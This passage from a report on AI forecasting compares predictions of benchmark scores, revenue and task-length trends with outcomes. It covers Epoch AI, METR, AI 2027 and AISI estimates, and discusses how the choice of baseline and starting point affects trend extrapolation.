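| OSWorld (computer use) | 24.5 | 60 | 72.6 | 48.1 | 12.6 |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 24 | 40 | 40.7 | 16.7 | 0.7 |

The forecasters beat persistence, which assumes no change, on all five. This is evidence of foresight, but persistence is too easy a baseline because AI scores have been rising for years. A fairer baseline would extend the existing trend.

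Epoch AI did not score the forecasts against such a baseline, but its analysis suggests that extending trends would sometimes have helped. Some people who guessed too low on Cybench had reasoned from how hard the tasks seemed instead of extending past results. Extending a trend can also produce a forecast that is too low. Leading AI companies' combined annualized revenue was about $6.4 billion at the end of 2024. Tripling it, the top of the range that many forecasters used, gives $19.2 billion for the end of 2025, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion.

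In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the evaluation group METR, compares her own forecast with a trend. METR measures the length of software task that a model completes about half the time, where length is how long the task takes a human. In January 2026 the record was about five hours, and the long-run trend implied a little under 20 hours by the end of the year. Cotra forecast 24 hours because progress seemed to be speeding up. Within weeks, a new model had an estimated score of about 12 hours.

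Cotra concluded that the forecast was much too low. But the new estimate is very uncertain. Its 95% interval runs from 5.3 to 66 hours, which includes the six or seven hours the long-run trend would have implied by then. The result favors Cotra's upward adjustment over the plain trend but doesn't establish that the adjustment was right.

Forecasts can also overestimate the pace of change. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared measured progress with their own scenario of very rapid AI development. They found that progress was at about 65% of the predicted pace, and later revised that figure to about 75%.

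Each of these comparisons covers a few forecasts, and none scores a large set of them against a trend rule fixed in advance. Such a rule would be hard to choose because the estimated trend keeps changing. According to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, AISI estimated in November 2025 that the length of hacking task models can complete was doubling every 8 months, and in February 2026 that it was doubling every 4.7 months. In a year, the length would grow about 2.8-fold at the first rate and about 5.9-fold at the second. Newer models then exceeded the earlier projections.

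Todd partly blames the same difficulty. In early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so Todd's forecasts often fell halfway between the old trend and the new one.

On FrontierMath, the choice of starting point can change the forecast greatly. A percentage cannot keep doubling, so the trend is measured in odds, the ratio of solved to unsolved problems, which can grow by the same factor each year. The best score at the end of 2025 was about 41%. If the trend starts a year earlier with o3's 24%, the odds roughly doubled over 2025, and extending that growth gives about 55% for September 2026. If it starts with the 2% that models scored just before o3, the odds grew about 34-fold, which gives about 91%. A tester who chose the starting point after seeing the actual score of 94% could make the trend look either far too slow or nearly right.
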